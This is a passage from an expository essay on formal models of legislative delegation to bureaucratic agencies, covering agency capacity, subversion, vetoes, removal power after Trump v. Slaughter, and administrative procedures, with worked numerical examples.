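When the agency shifts its aim a little further from a, it loses 2(a − y) per unit of movement. In return, an unlawful result becomes less likely, but by no more than 1/Ω per unit, which is the height of the error distribution at its peak. The agency will therefore never move further from its ideal point than

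F / 2Ω

This formula applies when F is less than 2Ω². For more capable agencies, the furthest move is F/√(2Ω² + F), which approaches √F as errors disappear.

Suppose the legislature wants 0, the agency has a bias of 0.5, and F is 0.25 (for example, a one-in-four chance of a penalty worth 1). The table shows the cap on results that brings the agency's aim as close to 0 as possible.

| Largest error Ω | Best cap | Agency's aim | Legislature's expected loss |
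|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.307 |

In the last row, 0.167 of the loss comes from the errors themselves, which Huber and McCarty call the *efficiency effect*. The other 0.141 is the *compliance effect*. An agency that might miss by as much as 1 is little safer if it aims slightly lower, so it concedes little to comply.

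A stricter law makes this agency less obedient. If the legislature lowers the cap from 0.375 to 0, the agency raises its aim from 0.375 to 0.43, because it would break the law most of the time anyway. If the cap is −0.5, the agency ignores it and aims at 0.5.

### More discretion for the more distant agency

*Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (Huber and McCarty 2004) argues that standard principles of delegation no longer hold when capacity is low. The example shows how the ally principle can fail. Ω stays at 1, the agency's bias varies, and the legislature chooses the looser cap whenever two caps would produce the same aim. As the ally principle predicts, the best cap tightens at first. An agency with no bias needs no cap, and the best cap is 0.6 for a bias of 0.05 and 0 for a bias of 0.125. But 0.125 is also the furthest the agency will move. An agency with a larger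 bias would not obey a tight cap, so the legislature has to loosen the cap as the bias grows, to 0.175 for a bias of 0.3 and 0.375 for a bias of 0.5.

The advice to appoint an ally still holds, and it matters more when agencies are less capable. With a capable agency (Ω = 0), the legislature gets its ideal outcome as long as the agency's bias is no more than 0.5, because the threat of punishment is enough. With a less capable agency (Ω = 1), reducing the bias from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the legislature's loss from 0.307 to 0.167.

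Competence can still matter more than agreement. The legislature loses 0.104 with an agency whose bias is 0.5 and whose largest error is 0.5, but 0.167 with a perfect ally whose largest error is 1. Huber and McCarty argue that a Democratic legislature should prefer capable Republican bureaucrats to incapable ones, since capable officials make it easier for the parties to agree on a law. This differs from the earlier cases in which an amateur did better than an expert, because the amateur in those cases knew less but carried out policy perfectly.

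Their pension example doesn't fit the model very well, though. Subordinates who favour certain applicants have goals of their own, much like the staff in Jo's model, and there is no reason for their errors to average zero. The legislature may be mistaking disagreement lower down in the agency for low capacity.

### Whether to pass a law at all

Low capacity can also stop a legislature from acting. With Ω at 1 and a bias of 0.5, the expected loss from a new programme is 0.307, so the legislature leaves in place any status quo within about 0.55 of its ideal point. Even with a perfectly allied agency, the legislature would leave in place a status quo up to 0.41 away.

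If the same agency already runs the programme that the legislature wants to change, however, the errors occur whether or not the law changes, so only the compliance effect matters. The legislature would then act on any status quo more than 0.375 away.

Huber and McCarty compare this prediction with Valerie Heitshusen and Garry Young's counts of changes to the United States Code. Congress made an average of 240 changes per two-year term in the ten years before the Pendleton Act of 1883, and about 340 in the following decade. By 1920, civil service rules covered 80 percent of the federal workforce, up from 20 percent ten years after the act, and the number of changes had passed 1,300. The increase began before the Progressive movement was at its height, so that movement can't fully explain it. Huber and McCarty don't claim to show causation. A growing industrial economy would have produced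 demand for both more laws and better administrators, so the pattern only weakly supports the model.

Huber and McCarty's model also differs from Daniel Carpenter's history of American agencies. In Carpenter's account, departments with a reputation for competence gained freedom to innovate without explicit approval from Congress. In the model, competent agencies get more programmes to run, but under tighter instructions.

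The 2004 article concludes that politicians in countries with weak bureaucracies are trapped, with little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or institutions such as courts. The example suggests one reason, which is that both kinds of reform improve compliance less when capacity is low. Cutting the largest error from 1 to 0.9 moves the agency only 0.014 closer to the legislature, whereas cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it 0.063 closer. Similarly, strengthening the courts by raising F by 0.1 moves the agency by 0.05 when Ω is 1 and by 0.1 when Ω is 0.5. But the same small improvement in capacity also reduces the loss from errors, by 0.032 at the low level and 0.015 at the higher one, so weak compliance gains create a trap only if reform is also difficult or politically damaging.

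### Legislatures that struggle to write detailed laws

Ireland's law against sexual harassment was precise, while Germany's left much more to interpretation. Huber and Shipan, in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), argue that lawmakers' political environment predicts such differences.

Huber and Shipan keep the ally principle's prediction that disagreement leads to tighter laws. They also consider the legislature's capacity to write such laws, the bargaining between those who must approve them, and politicians' other means of getting the outcomes they want.

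Capacity can be added to Epstein and O'Halloran's model by making limits costly to write. Suppose each unit by which a law reduces d, below the point where the limit would never bind, takes drafting effort worth k. A legislature with experienced staff and long sessions has a low k, and one that meets for a few weeks a year has a high one. If a limit is worth writing at all, the best one is

d = R − √(a² − 2kR)

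With no drafting effort this is the familiar R − a. The table gives the results for R = 1.

| Drafting effort k | Bias of 0.3 | Bias of 0.5 | Bias of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.08 | no limit | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 0.12 | no limit | no limit | 0.50 |

A weaker legislature grants more discretion to every agency in the table. It also responds less to moderate disagreement. As bias rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the most capable legislature cuts discretion from 0.70 to 0.50, while the least capable one still sets no limit. Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, graduate students' reading notes on the book, similarly lists an interaction between conflict and capacity, especially where capacity is generally low.

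Other means of control can replace statutory detail. Suppose k is 0.08, the bias is 0.5, and a court has a one-in-four chance of moving the outcome to the legislature's ideal point, whatever the statute permits. The limit of 0.70 is then no longer worth the drafting effort, and the legislature does better to set no limit. If drafting took no effort, the same court would not change the best limit, because it would reduce the loss from every limit by the same proportion.

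Bargaining matters because legislators must agree on the details to pass a detailed law. According to the notes, conflict between the two chambers in presidential systems gives agencies more discretion. So two chambers that distrust an agency may still pass a vague law if they cannot agree on its instructions.

### Agencies that deliberately exceed their limits

In Huber and McCarty's model, an agency may break the law by accident. Gailmard (2002), in *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, studies *subversion*, in which an expert agency deliberately exceeds its limits at some loss to itself. Surprisingly, he concludes that bureaucrats want subversion to be difficult and legislators want it to be relatively easy.

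For example, suppose that R = 1 and that the agency with a bias of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 3s² when it exceeds its cap by s. When it wants to exceed the cap, it goes only a quarter as far as it would without the penalty. Because the agency will stretch the law when the shock is severe, the legislature can lower the cap from 0.5 to 0.17. The agency then gets its ideal outcome a third of the time instead of half the time. The legislature's expected loss falls from 0.167 to 0.139, while the agency's rises from 0.167 to 0.296, including the penalties. The agency would be better off if it could not break the law, because the legislature would then set a higher cap.

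The conclusion depends on how penalties work. Suppose the agency loses a flat 0.25 for any breach, whatever its size. The tightest useful cap is 1, at which the agency just obeys. A tighter cap would not help the legislature, because after extreme shocks the agency would accept the penalty and do what it wanted. The legislature now loses 0.208, compared with 0.167 when the agency must obey, and the agency loses only 0.021, so both sides' preferences are reversed. Huber and McCarty also assume a flat penalty, and in their model a larger one makes it easier for politicians to get the policy they want. The legislature prefers easy subversion only if penalties grow with the size of the breach.

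Gailmard's legislature can also investigate the policy problem before it delegates, which reduces the agency's advantage in expertise. It has more reason to do so when the agency disagrees with it. Suppose the effort of investigating lowers the legislature's payoff by 0.05, and the investigation reveals whether the shock is positive or negative, as the committee's report did in Epstein and O'Halloran's model. With an agency bias of 0.40, the information would raise the legislature's payoff by only 0.043, so it doesn't investigate and grants discretion of 0.60. With a bias of 0.45, the information would raise its payoff by 0.061, so it investigates. Because it is then less uncertain, it grants discretion of only 0.05.

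If the legislature's knowledge had stayed the same, that extra bias of 0.05 would have reduced discretion by only 0.05. Discretion fell further because the disagreement led the legislature to acquire its own expertise.

### Telling weak capacity from disagreement

A researcher who sees only a law can't tell which of these mechanisms produced it. In the drafting table, discretion of 0.70 is the best choice both for a capable legislature facing an agency with a bias of 0.3 and for a weaker legislature facing a bias of 0.5. The capable legislature chooses it because it trusts its agency more, and the weaker one because a tighter law would take too much work. Similarly, Germany's vaguer law is not evidence that German politicians trusted their officials more than Irish politicians trusted theirs.

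Huber and McCarty predict that politicians will write more detailed instructions for competent officials than for incompetent ones, because competent officials will follow them. This holds even though incompetent officials might seem to need more detail. If they are right, a researcher who treats broad laws as a sign of trust could mistake an agency's incompetence for politicians' trust in it.

Compliance can help show whether an agency has broad discretion because it is a close ally or because its capacity is weak. A close ally with broad discretion should rarely need to break the law. In the example with a largest error of 1 and a bias of 0.5, half of all results exceed the cap even though the legislature has set it as well as it can. Frequent breaches of a loose law therefore suggest weak capacity, although bad drafting could also cause them.

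Timing may also help distinguish the effects of disagreement from those of weak capacity, because an election can change the policy distance between a legislature and an agency within months, while staff and administrative skill usually change more slowly. If laws become narrower soon after another party wins the executive, disagreement is a more likely cause than a change in capacity. If they don't, the ally principle may still be right, because a legislature with few staff may want narrower laws but be unable to write them. The fairest test is in legislatures that can write detailed laws.

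If Gailmard is right that a legislature's expertise is partly a result of disagreement, researchers who address the problem by comparing only legislatures with equal expertise can miss much of the effect they are looking for. It is safer to hold constant the staffing and session lengths that were fixed before the disagreement arose than the expertise the legislature gained afterward.

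## Vetoes, changes of government and commitment

A legislature would choose the limit d = R − a if it could write the law alone and rewrite it whenever the agency's goals changed. But in the United States, the president can veto any bill, including one that takes power away from his own administration. The members who pass a law may also be out of office by the time an opponent inherits it. A legislature that expects this should sometimes give a current ally less discretion, or prefer an agent whose goals are further from its own but who will still be there after the next election.

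### Power that is hard to take back

Studies of whether Congress delegates more when one party controls both branches have had mixed results. Craig Volden offered an explanation in 2002, which Wikisum's *A formal model of the politics of delegation* summarises. Congress should delegate more under unified government because it shares the president's goals. But under divided government, the president tries to keep the authority he already has, especially if the agency shares his views. Discretion therefore depends on existing law as well as on preferences. Volden's model contradicts Epstein and O'Halloran's claim that adding a veto would leave their predictions unchanged.

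Adding a veto to Epstein and O'Halloran's own model shows when their claim holds. Suppose the agency shares the president's ideal point a, and existing law already gives it a limit of D. More discretion can only help the president, so he signs any increase and vetoes any cut. The floor wants a limit of R − a. The result is

d = max(D, R − a)

If the agency has no discretion yet (D = 0), the veto never matters and the original predictions hold. They can fail once the agency has discretion. Suppose R = 1 and Congress sets a discretion limit of 0.9 for a president at 0.1. A president at 0.5 then takes office. Congress would like to cut the limit to 0.5, but he vetoes the bill, so Congress has an expected loss of 0.196 instead of 0.167. Both presidents have the same discretion, even though the second is five times as far from Congress as the first.

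Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, so the result also depends on the member whose vote completes that majority. If this member is at 0.2, his preferred limit is exactly 0.9 and he won't support any cut. If he is at 0.1, Congress can lower the limit to about 0.53.

A president may also veto a new grant of authority if it goes to an agency he doesn't control. Suppose the law fixes policy at 0, and Congress wants to give full discretion to an independent commission at −0.4. The commission would reduce Congress's expected loss from 0.333 to 0.16. But it would raise the loss of a president at 0.5 from 0.583 to 0.81, so he would veto the bill.

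Legislators may delegate because laws are difficult to change. A fixed law has different effects as conditions change. In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, Callander and Krehbiel (2012) show that two things critics complain about, supermajority requirements and excessive agency autonomy, can together protect policy from this drift.

### Choosing discretion before losing office

A Congress that expects vetoes will be more careful about its first grant. Suppose again that the president is at 0.1. With probability q, the next one will be at 0.5, and otherwise the next one will also be at 0.1. If Congress keeps the baseline at 0, can raise the limit later but can't lower it, and gives both terms equal weight, the best initial limit satisfies

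(1 − d)² = (2 × 0.1² + 0.5²q) / (2 + q)

With an even chance of a hostile successor, Congress sets the limit at about 0.76. The limit would be 0.9 if Congress considered only the current president's views, but the law will also apply to the next president.

An expiry date would avoid the problem. If the grant lapsed at the end of the term and left no discretion in place, Congress could safely allow discretion of 0.9 now. It could then offer a hostile successor 0.5, which he would sign because he would otherwise have none. But Congress would have to pass a new law each time the grant expired, and it may fail to do so for reasons unrelated to the agency.

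Politicians can also make an agency hard for anyone to control, themselves included. This insulation makes the agency less efficient, but it stops the opposition from taking it over. Sasso (2017), in *Three Essays on Delegation*, attributes this argument to Terry Moe, and to Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle. Sasso also cites a model by Rui de Figueiredo in which parties likely to lose power often choose to insulate their policies despite the inefficiency.

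Suppose Congress can set up a commission at 0.2 whose members keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands. With the commission's best limit of 0.8, Congress's loss over two terms is 0.069. With an agency under presidential control and an even chance of a hostile successor, the loss is 0.107, even when Congress sets the limit with that risk in mind. The commission is therefore the better choice, although it is twice as far from Congress as the current president is. The ally principle fails here if Congress applies it only to today's distances.

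Sasso proposes a form of insurance that needs no special legal protection. In his model, an agency chooses a policy's position and can also improve its quality, which everyone values. The improvement is specific to that policy, so a successor who moves the policy loses the improvement. He gives the example of Washington and Colorado, which legalised marijuana while a friendly administration held office. Both states stressed the tax revenue, which would appeal even to people who didn't favour legalisation.

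For example, suppose the incumbent's ideal point is 0, his rival's is 1, and each receives a payoff equal to the policy's quality minus his squared distance from it. Without an agency, quality is zero, and a rival who wins sets policy at 1, which gives the incumbent −1. An agency that chooses 0.3 has to supply quality of 0.49 to make the rival willing to keep the policy. The incumbent then gets 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40 whoever wins the election, which is more than the 0 he would get from his ideal point with no quality. If there were no rival, the agency would need quality of only 0.09 to satisfy the incumbent, whose payoff would then be 0. The possibility of losing can therefore make an incumbent with a friendly agency better off.

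The incumbent can do even better with an agency whose preferred policy lies on the opposite side of his own from his rival's. A policy at 0 needs quality of 1 to survive and gives him a payoff of 1, while a policy at −0.2 needs quality of 1.44 and gives him a payoff of 1.40. He therefore prefers this agency to a perfect ally, as long as it is willing to do the extra work. Sasso finds that a legislator who can choose his agent prefers one opposed to his likely successor.

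An incumbent who is likely enough to lose will delegate even to an agency that leans towards his rival. Suppose the agency would choose a policy of 0.7 with quality of 0.09, and the rival would keep that policy. Delegating gives the incumbent −0.40 now and −0.40 again if he loses, whereas keeping the decision gives him 0 now and −1 if he loses. He does better to delegate if his chance of losing is above two-thirds. Polarization can also make delegation more attractive, because it makes the rival's free choice worse for the incumbent.

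All this requires that quality can't be transferred to another policy. Expertise in Epstein and O'Halloran's model is general, since an agency that knows the shock can hit any target. A successor could keep such an agency and give it a new target, so its knowledge would not protect the old policy.

### Dividing the work between the branches

Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet (2024), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making*, ask which decisions a society should leave to its legislature and which to an executive agency. In their model, the same two factions compete for control of either institution. An executive from the faction in power may choose any policy the mandate permits. In the legislature, the faction in power may also go outside the permitted policies if the other faction agrees.

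Suppose the best policy for the public is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. One faction wants a policy 0.5 higher than the public's best and the other wants one 0.5 lower, and each has an even chance of holding power. An executive with no limits always sets policy 0.5 away from the public's best, for a squared loss of 0.25. The best mandate, which permits anything between −0.5 and 0.5, reduces the average loss to 0.167.

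Now suppose the legislature decides, starting from a policy of 0. If the best policy for the public is 0.3, the factions want 0.8 and −0.2, so they can't agree and policy stays where it is. If the best policy is 0.8, they want 1.3 and 0.3. Both gain from an increase, so policy rises to 0.6 or 0.3, depending on who holds power. The average loss over all cases is 0.125, lower than under the executive. Dovis and colleagues cite transfer programmes as an example. These hardly change in small recessions, but both American parties agreed to expand them after 2008 and again in 2020.

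The executive does better when both factions are biased in the same direction, perhaps because interest groups have captured them. If the public wants 0 and the factions want 0.5 and 1.5, the factions will agree to raise policy to 0.5 or 1. A court can prevent this by holding an agency to a narrow mandate. Dovis and colleagues therefore assign policies with a large bias to the executive and give it little discretion. This contradicts the common view that legislatures delegate to agencies for their flexibility.

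As in the ally principle, a more biased executive gets less discretion. But in this model a larger bias also strengthens the case for using the executive at all, because the legislature would share the bias and be harder to restrain. Neither branch has more expertise in the model, so it doesn't show that Congress should write its own wastewater standards whenever the parties disagree about them.

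A narrow mandate also has to last, but in the example both factions would like to abandon it, so Dovis and colleagues conclude that it isn't credible. Monetary policy is different because people who expect a government to create inflation build it into wages and prices, and the government then suffers the inflation without much benefit. Both parties may therefore want to limit their own discretion, which helps explain why central banks can have durable inflation targets.

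### Firms that fear changing rules

Firms may put off investing if they can't predict what regulators will require. In *Rule versus discretion*, Montagnes and Wolton (2017) show that a fixed rule can then be better than delegating to an unbiased agent, even though the rule can't adapt to circumstances. They also find conditions under which a biased agent is best.

Suppose the best requirement is equally likely to be any value between 0.2 and 0.8, and a firm will build a plant only if it expects the requirement to average 0.4 or less. An unbiased regulator would set 0.5 on average, so the firm would not build. A rule fixed at 0.4 attracts the firm, at an expected policy loss of 0.04. A regulator who always sets the requirement 0.1 too low also attracts it, and the loss is only 0.01 because she still responds to circumstances. But if the firm has to design its plant around one exact requirement,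 only a fixed rule will attract it.

The legislature may therefore appoint a lenient regulator even without lobbying. Montagnes and Wolton warn that studies of business influence need to allow for this. The appointment also creates a commitment problem, because the legislature would prefer an unbiased regulator once the plant is built. The firm will build only if it expects the lenient regulator to keep her job.

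### The president's power to fire

For most of the past century, Congress could provide that kind of security. The Federal Trade Commission has five seats with seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. The law let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of these. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

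The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases in-house or sues on behalf of the United States. The Congressional Research Service concludes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will.

The Federal Reserve may be an exception, but accounts of *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, differ on how firm that exception is. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) describes the constitutional question as unresolved. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook could remain a governor while her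 case continues.

Epstein and O'Halloran assume that the president installs an agency head who shares his views. This assumption used to fit commissions poorly, because their members outlasted the president who chose them. It now fits much better, though still not exactly, because the Senate confirms nominees and career staff have their own views. However, Justice Gorsuch notes in his concurrence that a 2026 regulation removes the usual job protection from tens of thousands more positions.

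If a president at 0.5 takes control of the commission at 0.2 and the limit stays at 0.8, Congress's expected loss per term rises from 0.035 to 0.185. Congress would then prefer a limit of 0.5, but the president can veto the change. Gorsuch describes the same "ratchet effect", in which Congress may need a veto-proof supermajority to retrieve powers it gave away by a simple majority. Here a court decision can turn an agency against Congress, as an election does in Volden's account.

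Gorsuch doubts that Congress would have delegated so much if it had known that presidents would control these agencies. But he concedes that Congress also gave broad powers to agencies whose heads presidents could always fire, so job protection can't have been essential every time. The majority argues that insulating an agency from the president tends to make it more responsive to Congress. If so, independent commissions were closer allies of Congress than executive agencies, and the ally principle predicts that Congress would give the commissions more discretion.

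Presidential control can also help Congress if the president is a closer ally than the agency. *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* finds that both branches are more likely to gain from executive review when their preferences are fairly close and the agency's are further from the legislature's. With an agency at 0.6 and a president at 0.2, full presidential control would reduce the legislature's loss from 0.36 to 0.04.

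Congress still has ways to limit a president it distrusts. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, and supermajority voting that would require the consent of a commissioner from the minority party. If a five-member commission needed four votes to act, a president who fired every minority commissioner would leave it unable to act. A president who wanted new regulations would therefore have a reason to keep at least one of them, but the rule wouldn't restrain a president who was happy for the commission to do nothing.

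## Administrative procedures written into the law

A quorum rule like the one the Congressional Research Service suggests lets a commission adopt the same regulations as before, but changes who has to agree to them. Congress writes many such rules, which can require an agency to hold hearings, consult another department, meet a standard of evidence or report back, or give chosen groups the right to object or sue. The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1970 fixed the words of the warning on every packet, but left later advertising rules to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission had to wait until July 1971, tell Congress before issuing such a rule, and report to it every year. Of the 257 major postwar laws that Epstein and O'Halloran coded, 55 percent required reports, 29 percent consultation and 12 percent public hearings.

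Procedural rules can change what an agency does without changing its range of choices. American law makes a drug company prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. If officials instead had to prove that the drug was harmful, the same officials, with the same power to refuse, would approve more drugs. The Clean Water Act allows citizens to sue the head of the Environmental Protection Agency for neglecting a duty that the act makes mandatory, so the agency can't quietly miss its deadlines. After Congress began requiring environmental impact statements for military base closings, the closings stopped, although the Defense Department still had the formal power to close bases.

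### Carrying the bargain forward

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that politicians write much of administrative law to keep control of policy. They considered it safer to prevent policy drift than to rely on punishing it afterward, because monitoring takes time and the House, the Senate or the President may refuse to move policy back once it has drifted.

Procedures can help legislators control an agency in several ways, according to the passages quoted in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*. Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency has to publish a proposed wastewater rule and invite comments. Paper mills then learn of the rule before it takes effect and can alert their representatives, which makes the threat of sanctions more believable. If the mills can also challenge the rule in court, they and the judges do much of the enforcement that legislators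 would otherwise have to do. The agency also has to spend staff time answering the mills' objections, so a rule the mills oppose takes more effort than one they accept. A Congress that wanted stricter rules could give the same rights to fishermen.

The legislators also need protection from each other. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and colleagues, 1989) describes procedures as an advance agreement that limits later opportunism by legislators and the president. Each has a reason to push the agency away from the deal once the law has passed. Suppose a House at −0.3 and a Senate at 0.3 agree on an outcome of 0, which gives each a quadratic loss of 0.09. If each then lobbies the agency and has an even chance of getting exactly what it wants, both expect to lose 0.18. Both therefore gain from a procedure that makes the agency hard for either to capture.

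Courts can also upset the bargain. According to Wikisum's notes on the 1989 article, which uses the Environmental Protection Agency as its case study, vague mandates and weak standards for judicial review let judges shape policy as they see fit. More exact procedures give judges less discretion.

Administrative procedures preserve the original deal only if the groups with procedural rights still want roughly what the enacting coalition wanted. If fishermen with a right to object later sell their boats to hotel developers, the right remains but serves someone else's purposes.

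### Other explanations for the same rules

A legislature with no interest in controlling an agency might well require it to hold a hearing before revoking someone's licence, simply because that is fair. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is a difficult case for the control argument because it covers nearly all federal agencies, including ones that much later coalitions created for different purposes. A general law like this can protect individuals and make policy harder to change, but it is poorly suited to preserving the terms of one deal. Rules written for a single programme are better evidence of control.

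Medicare's reform of doctors' fees offers a direct test of the control argument. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines the comments that doctors sent to the agency running the programme. If Congress had stacked the deck in favour of the doctors the reform was supposed to benefit, the agency should have been most responsive to them. Instead, it was more responsive to those who expected their fees to fall. The article acknowledges that Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways. Shapiro, in *The Revenge of the Enacting Coalition*, also describes the control argument as a claim that procedures make the coalition's preferred decisions as likely as possible, which one reform can't refute. But the Medicare case does suggest that an open invitation to comment favours whoever has most to lose, and they may not be the people Congress meant to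 help.

Procedures also depend on enforcement. The Paperwork Reduction Act applies whenever an agency collects information from a substantial number of businesses in an industry, but *Regulatory Pluralism Empirical Analysis* (2023) lists it among laws the government almost never enforces. The usual explanation is that the president chooses not to, and that courts defer to him. If so, this procedure restrains agencies only when the president wants it to, so it does little for a Congress that distrusts him.

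Agencies can also turn procedures to their own advantage. The political scientist Rachel Potter, interviewed in Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies act strategically to insulate themselves when they write rules. For instance, an agency that controls when a comment period opens could choose a month when its critics are busy. Procedures may therefore fail at the purpose McCubbins, Noll and Weingast attribute to them, even if Congress wrote them for that purpose.

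### Control at the expense of expertise

Bawn argues in *Political Control Versus Expertise* (1995) that even when procedures work as intended, those that make an agency technically competent often let policy drift, while those that keep it politically responsive produce little new information about what a policy will do.

In Bawn's model, a legislative coalition chooses the agency's expected preferences and how independent it will be. Procedures affect preferences by determining whom the agency hears from, as Wikisum explains. The agency may listen mainly to the industry it regulates, to congressional committees or to its own professionals. Since the coalition can't predict exactly what the agency will want, it chooses an average ideal point and a spread around it. More independence reduces technical uncertainty, because the agency can use more of what it knows, but it also widens the spread.

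Bawn finds that the best procedures may maximise competence, maximise control or mix the two, depending on how much technical uncertainty there is and how uncertain the agency's ideal point is. To see why an extreme can be best, suppose that technical variance falls by the same amount with each step towards agency independence, by 0.333 in total, and that the variance of the agency's ideal point rises at its own constant rate. If that rise totals 0.2, every step helps the coalition, so it should choose full independence. If it totals 0.5, every step hurts, so it should choose none. A mixture is best only when the early steps remove more technical variance, or add less variance to the ideal point, than the later ones.

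A second illustration, which is also not Bawn's own model, puts the trade-off in terms of bias and the policy shock. Let s be the strength of the procedures, from 0 to 1. They cut the agency's bias from a to (1 − s)a, but they also keep it from offsetting the whole shock, which leaves a variance of s²σ². The legislature's expected loss is

(1 − s)²a² + s²σ²

and the best strength is

s = a² / (a² + σ²)

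With a = 0.5 and σ² = 1/3, this is 0.43. Procedures reduce the legislature's loss from 0.25 to 0.143, of which 0.082 comes from the remaining bias and 0.061 from the part of the shock that the agency no longer offsets.

Suppose a procedure requires longer hearings and stronger evidence for larger changes, so that moving policy a distance p from the baseline takes the agency effort worth κp². The agency then goes only part of the way to the policy it wants, setting p = (1 − s)(a − ω), where s = κ/(1 + κ). The legislature would like to discourage only the moves that serve the agency's bias, but the procedure also discourages moves that offset the shock, because a hearing officer can't tell the two apart.

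The table compares these procedures with the best limit on discretion, again with R = 1.

| Agency's bias a | Best strength s | Loss with procedures | Loss with the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.143 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.236 | 0.324 |

The best procedures get tighter as the agency's bias grows and looser as uncertainty grows, so both familiar predictions still hold in a new form. Procedures do better than a limit once the bias passes about 0.27. They constrain the agency slightly in every decision, whereas a limit constrains it only at the edge of its permitted range.

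That comparison ignores the effort the agency puts into its hearings, which averages 0.143 when the bias is 0.5. If the legislature pays for this effort through the agency's budget and counts it in full, its total expected loss becomes

(1 − s)a² + sσ²

which is 0.286, worse than having no procedures at all. The formula gives its lowest value at one end or the other, so such a legislature is back to the all-or-nothing choice between a² and σ². The case for this kind of procedure therefore depends on the work falling on someone the legislature doesn't mind burdening. Terry Moe, whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote, thought legislators often accept the damage knowingly. In his account they saddle agencies with cumbersome and technically inappropriate structures for the sake of what he calls "public protection", and the agencies do their jobs worse as a result.

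### Why not pay the agency instead?

A menu law, such as a charge of 2a for each unit by which the agency raises policy, could in principle discourage bias without discouraging expertise. In *Discretion Rather than Rules*, Gailmard compares the best menu law with the best limit on discretion and finds that which is better depends on whether the legislature can keep its promises.

Suppose the agency has a bias of 0.5, so the charge is 1 per unit, and a policy below 0 earns a refund at the same rate. If the shock is 0.6, the agency should report it, accept a policy of −0.6 and receive 0.6. But once Congress has read the report, it knows the shock and can set the policy without paying. An agency that expects this has no reason to report honestly. Gailmard shows that when the legislature can't commit to the schedule of policies and payments, the best limit on discretion gives it a better result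 than the best available menu law.

His comparison doesn't cover hearings or rights to sue, but the same problem seems less serious for them. The agency must spend effort answering objections whether or not Congress keeps its promises, and an aggrieved firm has its own reasons to go to court. This may be why legislators rely so much on such blunt procedures even though a well-designed payment would do less harm to expertise.

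### Reports and the power to act on them

Epstein and O'Halloran's 1994 article on administrative procedures connects the discretion Congress grants an agency with what Congress can do later. Congress knows less than the agency, but it may be able to learn more and reconsider the agency's policy. As its control over the later agenda grows and its informational disadvantage shrinks, Congress will delegate at least a minimum amount of discretion, however much it disagrees with the agency. This conclusion, quoted in Wikisum's *Epstein and O'Halloran*, seems to conflict with the ally principle, under which a sufficiently distant agency should get no discretion.

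A variation on the model with a limit d, simpler than their own game, shows how it can happen. Let R = 1 and the baseline be 0. The law makes the agency report the shock accurately along with its chosen policy, and Congress may then restore the baseline if it would prefer that. (When it is indifferent, it accepts the agency's policy.)

An agency with a bias of 2 would otherwise get no discretion. If the shock is 0.4, the agency would like to raise policy, but Congress would reverse any increase, so the outcome stays at 0.4. If the shock is −0.4, Congress would accept any increase that leaves the outcome at or below 0.4. With a limit of 2/3, the agency raises policy by the full amount and the outcome is 0.267, which is closer to 0 than −0.4 is. If the shock is −0.9, the same increase brings the outcome to −0.233. Discretion can now only help Congress, whose expected loss falls from 0.333 to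 0.185.

For an agency of any bias, the best limit becomes

d = max(R − a, 2R/3)

A close ally gets the same discretion as before. Every agency with a bias above R/3 gets discretion of 2R/3, whether its bias is 0.5 or 5. The ally principle still applies to the choice of agency, but only up to a bias of 1. Congress has a lower expected loss with an agency at 0.5 than with one at 2, but increasing the bias beyond 1 does not increase the loss.

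Congress needs both information and power. A report that Congress can't act on leaves the best limit at R − a. If Congress could reverse policies but never learned the shock, it would have to reject every increase from the agency with a bias of 2, because that agency would ask for the same increase whatever the shock. If Congress could write its own replacement policy after reading an accurate report, the outcome would always be 0 and the limit would no longer matter.

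The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the agency reports the shock accurately. An agency that wanted a higher policy would like to report a lower shock, so somebody has to check its report. Consultation requirements and rights for outside groups can help, provided the outsiders know enough to contradict the agency.

### Replacing a limit or accompanying it

McCubbins treats an agency's authority as the result of two choices, its regulatory scope and the procedures it must follow. Both choices depend on uncertainty and conflict of interest. Two illustrations suggest that the right combination of scope and procedures depends on what the procedures do.

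Procedures that make every departure harder can replace a limit. Suppose the agency has a bias of 0.5 and the procedures are set at their best strength, 0.43. The agency asks for its highest policy when the shock is −1, but the procedures restrain the agency so much that the outcome is −0.143, already lower than the legislature wants. An upper limit would constrain the agency in just these cases and lower the outcome further, so adding any limit that binds raises the legislature's loss.

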